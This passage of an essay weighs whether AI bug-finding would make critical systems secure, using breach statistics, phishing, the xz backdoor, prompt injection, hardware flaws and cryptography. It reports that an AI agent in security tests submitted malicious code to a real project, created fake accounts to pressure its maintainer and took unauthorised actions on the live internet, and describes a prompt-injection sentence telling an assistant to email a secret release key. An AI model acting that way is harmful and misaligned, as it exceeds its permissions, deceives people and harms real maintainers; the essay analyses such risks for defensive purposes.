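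For people whose browsers and phones update themselves, a reasonable guess is that the dangerous period will end between 2028 and 2032, and that until then they will be exposed for a few days at a time. Organisations that install updates late will probably remain in danger for longer, since Murphy and Stone expect many of them to invest only after attacks have done substantial damage. The EU will require free security updates from December 2027, which will help, but the rule mostly covers products sold after that date. If companies keep equipment for five to ten years, many will still have products in the mid-2030s that were sold before the rule began.

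For a device that can't accept updates, the transition may end only when its owner throws it away. If owners replace a tenth of the remaining devices each year, 35% will still be in use after ten years and 12% after twenty.

Much of that equipment runs factories, hospitals and water systems. The restricted claim is about what developers ship, so old machines don't refute it, but they do delay the benefits in some of the places where people need them most. In 2030, a manufacturer might sell a pump controller with no usable vulnerability. A city that installed its current controllers in 2020 and expects them to last 25 years would still be running the old ones in 2045, unless it paid to replace them early.

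## Attacks that need no undiscovered bug

Suppose the city does pay, and its new pump controllers have no usable vulnerability. An attacker can still call the control room, pretend to work for the manufacturer and ask an operator for the password. Premise 6 of Buterin's argument, that attackers can't reach what matters without an undiscovered bug, is false wherever a trick like this works.

### How breaches begin

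Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has probably the best figures on how attackers get in. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, collects cases from almost a hundred organisations, including insurers, police forces and security firms. The latest edition covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. For about 20,000 of them, it gives these shares for the attacker's first step:

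| First step | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 31% |
| Phishing, a deceptive message that asks for a click or a password | 16% |
| Using stolen passwords or other credentials | 13% |
| Pretexting, a live conversation built on a false story | 6% |

The remaining 34% began in other ways. The count leaves out breaches that came from employees' mistakes or from insiders who misused their access.

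Verizon counts each breach once, under the earliest step it could identify. If an employee types a password into a fake website and the attacker then logs in with it, the case counts as phishing. Attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches. They exploited a vulnerability at some stage in 32%, only slightly more than the 31% that began that way. Attackers who got in by other means therefore seem to have rarely needed to exploit a vulnerability later.

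Suppliers played a part in 48% of breaches. This figure overlaps with the others because Verizon includes cases where the attacker exploited a flaw in a supplier's product, as well as cases with no such flaw. In one recent campaign, attackers stole digital keys from Salesloft Drift, a sales tool that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. They used the keys to copy the records.

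Eliminating every software vulnerability would have prevented at most about a third of these breaches, and probably fewer, since some of the attackers would have bought a password instead. Many of the exploited vulnerabilities were also already known. Verizon looked at 991 vulnerabilities on CISA's list that attackers had used in the past year. Attackers used nearly half of them almost every day, and four fifths of that group had been public since 2023 or earlier.

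These figures are weak evidence about critical machines. Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data, so an attack that stopped a city's pumps without copying anything wouldn't count as one. The figures also end before AI models became good at finding bugs.

### Deceiving people

Verizon describes a common trick in which the attacker floods an employee's inbox with junk by signing them up for hundreds of mailing lists. The attacker then contacts the employee on Microsoft Teams, claims to be from the company's help desk, and offers to fix the problem if the employee will share control of the computer. The attacker uses that control to carry out the rest of the attack.

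Searching for bugs wouldn't stop this attack, because every program involved works as its makers intended. The screen-sharing tool shares the screen with the person the employee chose, so a proof that the tool is correct would still be valid.

Training helps, but not enough to protect a large organisation. When companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as a test, the median click rate is 1.4%. If 200 employees each have an independent 1.4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.986²⁰⁰, or about 94%. Tests by telephone and text message had a median success rate of about 2%, though Verizon had data on only 35 such tests.

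Criminals use AI for phishing too. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 people and groups that had misused its models for hacking. Of the break-in methods these users asked about, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploiting vulnerabilities. But phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in recent years, so well-written emails may not be fooling many more employees than clumsy ones did.

An attacker can also buy access that somebody else has stolen. Criminal brokers typically charge about $700 for an ordinary account at a company and about $1,300 for an administrator's. At these prices, an attacker often has little reason to look for a new vulnerability.

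### Wrong settings

Software without bugs can also be insecure because of how its owner set it up. Power, water and mining companies use wireless modems to connect to remote sites. In 2025, Verizon's scans of the internet found 45,000 to 50,000 modems of one type that the manufacturer no longer supported. Anyone could open their management pages. If a modem's owner never changed the default password, anyone who looks up that password can log in.

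Even experts make these mistakes. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but according to Anthropic, a wrong setting had connected them to the open internet.

Automatic checks can do more here than against deception. A statement such as "No test machine can reach the internet" is exact, so a tool can check it by examining every route through the network. Amazon offers its cloud customers a tool that uses mathematical proof to find data that outsiders can reach.

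Deciding what the settings should be is harder. Verizon questions what counts as an "excessive permission" when a cloud service may offer thousands of separate permissions and nobody has time to consider each one. Companies in its data took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts. Manufacturers could prevent some of these problems by choosing safer defaults, such as requiring the owner to set a password before a modem will connect.

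### Code from a trusted contributor

xz is a small program for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to its maintainer, Lasse Collin. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same attacker, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. By 2023 Tan was publishing the releases. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a backdoor, which let anyone with a certain secret key run commands on a machine through its remote-login program.

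Tan had taken steps to keep the backdoor from being found. In 2023 Tan persuaded Google's OSS-Fuzz team to switch off a feature in its tests of xz that might have exposed the backdoor. Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The instructions for unpacking it were in the release package that Linux distributors downloaded but not in the public source code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins took half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

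A search of the public source code would have found only some odd test files. A tool that compared the release package with the source code would probably have detected the extra instructions. A proof about the login program's own code wouldn't have helped, because the backdoor entered through a library and replaced one of the program's functions while it ran. An attempt to prove that all the code running together let only authorised people log in would have correctly failed, because the backdoor let others in. As with the navigation program in *Battlestar Galactica*, somebody other than the contributor has to do the checking.

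An AI tried something similar in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no harm. Its incident paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges.

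Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in a simulation. The model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

Jia Tan needed more than two years to win one maintainer's trust, but AI agents could try to win the trust of hundreds at once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Volunteers struggling with AI-generated bug reports may also be more willing to accept a stranger's help. Anna, who has 20 bugs to fix in five hours a week, might well welcome a contributor like Tan.

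### AI assistants that obey strangers

Suppose Anna asks an AI assistant to summarise new bug reports. One report contains a sentence telling any AI that reads it to email the project's secret release key to an address. The assistant should treat the sentence as part of the report, but may obey it instead. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The name comes from SQL injection, which developers can prevent by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it receives Anna's instructions and the bug report as one stream of text and has to infer which parts to follow. Better training makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. If a model resists 99.9% of attacks, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

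This is a bug, since nobody intends the assistant to obey strangers, but searching for it helps little because it is already well known and no patch fully removes it. Anna can still limit the damage by keeping the release key where the assistant can't read it and requiring her own approval before it sends anything. These limits are ordinary code outside the model, so developers can search that code for bugs or prove it correct.

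### Leaks in hardware

Like the processors that Meltdown affected, memory chips can violate the assumptions behind a proof. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data it had no permission to touch by reading nearby rows of memory more than a hundred thousand times in a fraction of a second. This effect, called Rowhammer, occurs because the rows are packed so closely that they disturb one another. If an attacker flips the bit that records whether he is an administrator, even a verified kernel will treat him as one.

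Chip designers can prove parts of a design correct before manufacture. They have done so more often since the 1990s, when a mistake in the Pentium processor's division circuit cost Intel $475 million. But these proofs cover only the chip's logic, so they don't rule out Rowhammer, which comes from the chip's physics. Software updates can mitigate some hardware flaws, but others remain until the owner replaces the chip.

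Most of these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the machine or to stand near it. Browsers and cloud computers are exposed because they run strangers' programs. A pump controller that sits behind a locked door and runs only its manufacturer's code is in much less danger.

### When the mathematics fails

Cryptography is the hardest case for Buterin, because an attacker can use a weakness in it to defeat fully correct code. Suppose the pump controller accepts only commands signed with the manufacturer's secret key. In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the controller stores a public number that is the product of two secret primes. If that number were 3,233, an attacker could quickly find that it is 53 × 61 and use the two primes to calculate the secret key. Real RSA numbers usually have more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor them with today's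 computers.

The developers can prove that the controller rejects every command without a valid signature, but they have to assume that forging a signature is hard. A proof of that would also show that P ≠ NP, which is perhaps the most famous open problem in computer science. Their main evidence for the assumption is that many capable people have tried to break the scheme and failed.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately shown some of the internet's cryptography to be weaker than people thought. No programmer made a mistake here, because the flaws are mathematical and were there from the start. The companies had told the US government, which on 2 December urged a faster move to the newer "post-quantum" standards that NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. The companies consider the weaknesses no immediate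 threat to the public, and the new standards don't have them.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They also did not reveal how much computing an attack would take, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent. But both companies have brought forward their move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the problem seriously.

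In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other targeted a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected any system in use.

Even checking such discoveries can be difficult. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can confirm an attack like the one on HAWK by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. An attack that only makes codebreaking somewhat faster is harder to confirm. A Lean proof can help, but an expert may still have to check that the theorem matches the intended claim.

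Fixing a broken algorithm is also much harder than fixing Anna's bug. Every program that uses the algorithm has the weakness, however well the program is written. A device also normally checks the signature on an update before installing it. If attackers can already forge that signature, the device can't distinguish the fix from a malicious update. Owners therefore have to switch algorithms before an attack becomes practical. Even then, attackers can later decrypt old messages they recorded before the switch.

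### What good design can prevent

Buterin could reply that developers can design systems to prevent many of these attacks. Cisco, which sells security products, recommends phishing-resistant logins and giving every person and AI agent only the permissions they need. With a phishing-resistant login, the user's device holds a secret key for each website and proves who is logging in by signing a message that contains fresh random data and the website's address. An employee who visits a fake site has no password to reveal, and the real site will reject anything signed for the fake one.

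Reproducible builds would make it harder to plant code. Anyone who builds the program from the same source gets exactly the same file, so independent people can compare their file with the release to see whether something was added. They have to start from the public source code, because anyone who started from xz's release package would have reproduced the backdoor too. A match shows only that the release corresponds to its source, so people or AIs still have to look for malicious changes in the source itself.

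Developers can also protect against an unexpected mathematical advance by requiring two signatures based on different problems, so that a forger has to break both schemes. Green thinks AI has become good at codebreaking at an ideal time, since the world is replacing its algorithms anyway. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green makes an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems, or that we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which people can encrypt messages with a key they already share but can't safely agree on one over a public network. Online shopping would be hard to secure in Minicrypt, but digital signatures would still be possible, so the pump controller could still verify its owner's commands.

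The restricted claim is also about control of critical systems, whereas most breaches Verizon counts are thefts of data from ordinary organisations. Attackers could steal a city's email every month without gaining control of its pumps. The pump controller could accept only commands signed by two operators, each with a physical key. It would have no password to steal and no AI assistant to mislead, and it would not run strangers' programs. For a small system like this, good design can make premise 6 nearly true.

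An attacker can deceive the people who have legitimate control of a system, such as the person who replaces lost keys. Where a command needs two operators' signatures, a convincing fake emergency might trick both into signing a harmful one. The controller would then correctly carry out an order its owners never wanted, unless it was designed to refuse dangerous orders even from authorised people. A mechanical valve, which Steffenson recommends, could limit the damage.

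The reply also doesn't help most organisations, which need to exchange files with strangers, reset forgotten passwords and connect to dozens of suppliers. Chauvin expects attackers to run out of zero-days eventually, but thinks AI-run intrusions may remain a big problem for much longer. Malicious software containing a capable AI could adapt to each computer it reached and write a personal message to everyone in the victim's address book. Chauvin thinks such attacks might make cybercrime against vulnerable people at least ten times as costly as now, even with better defences.
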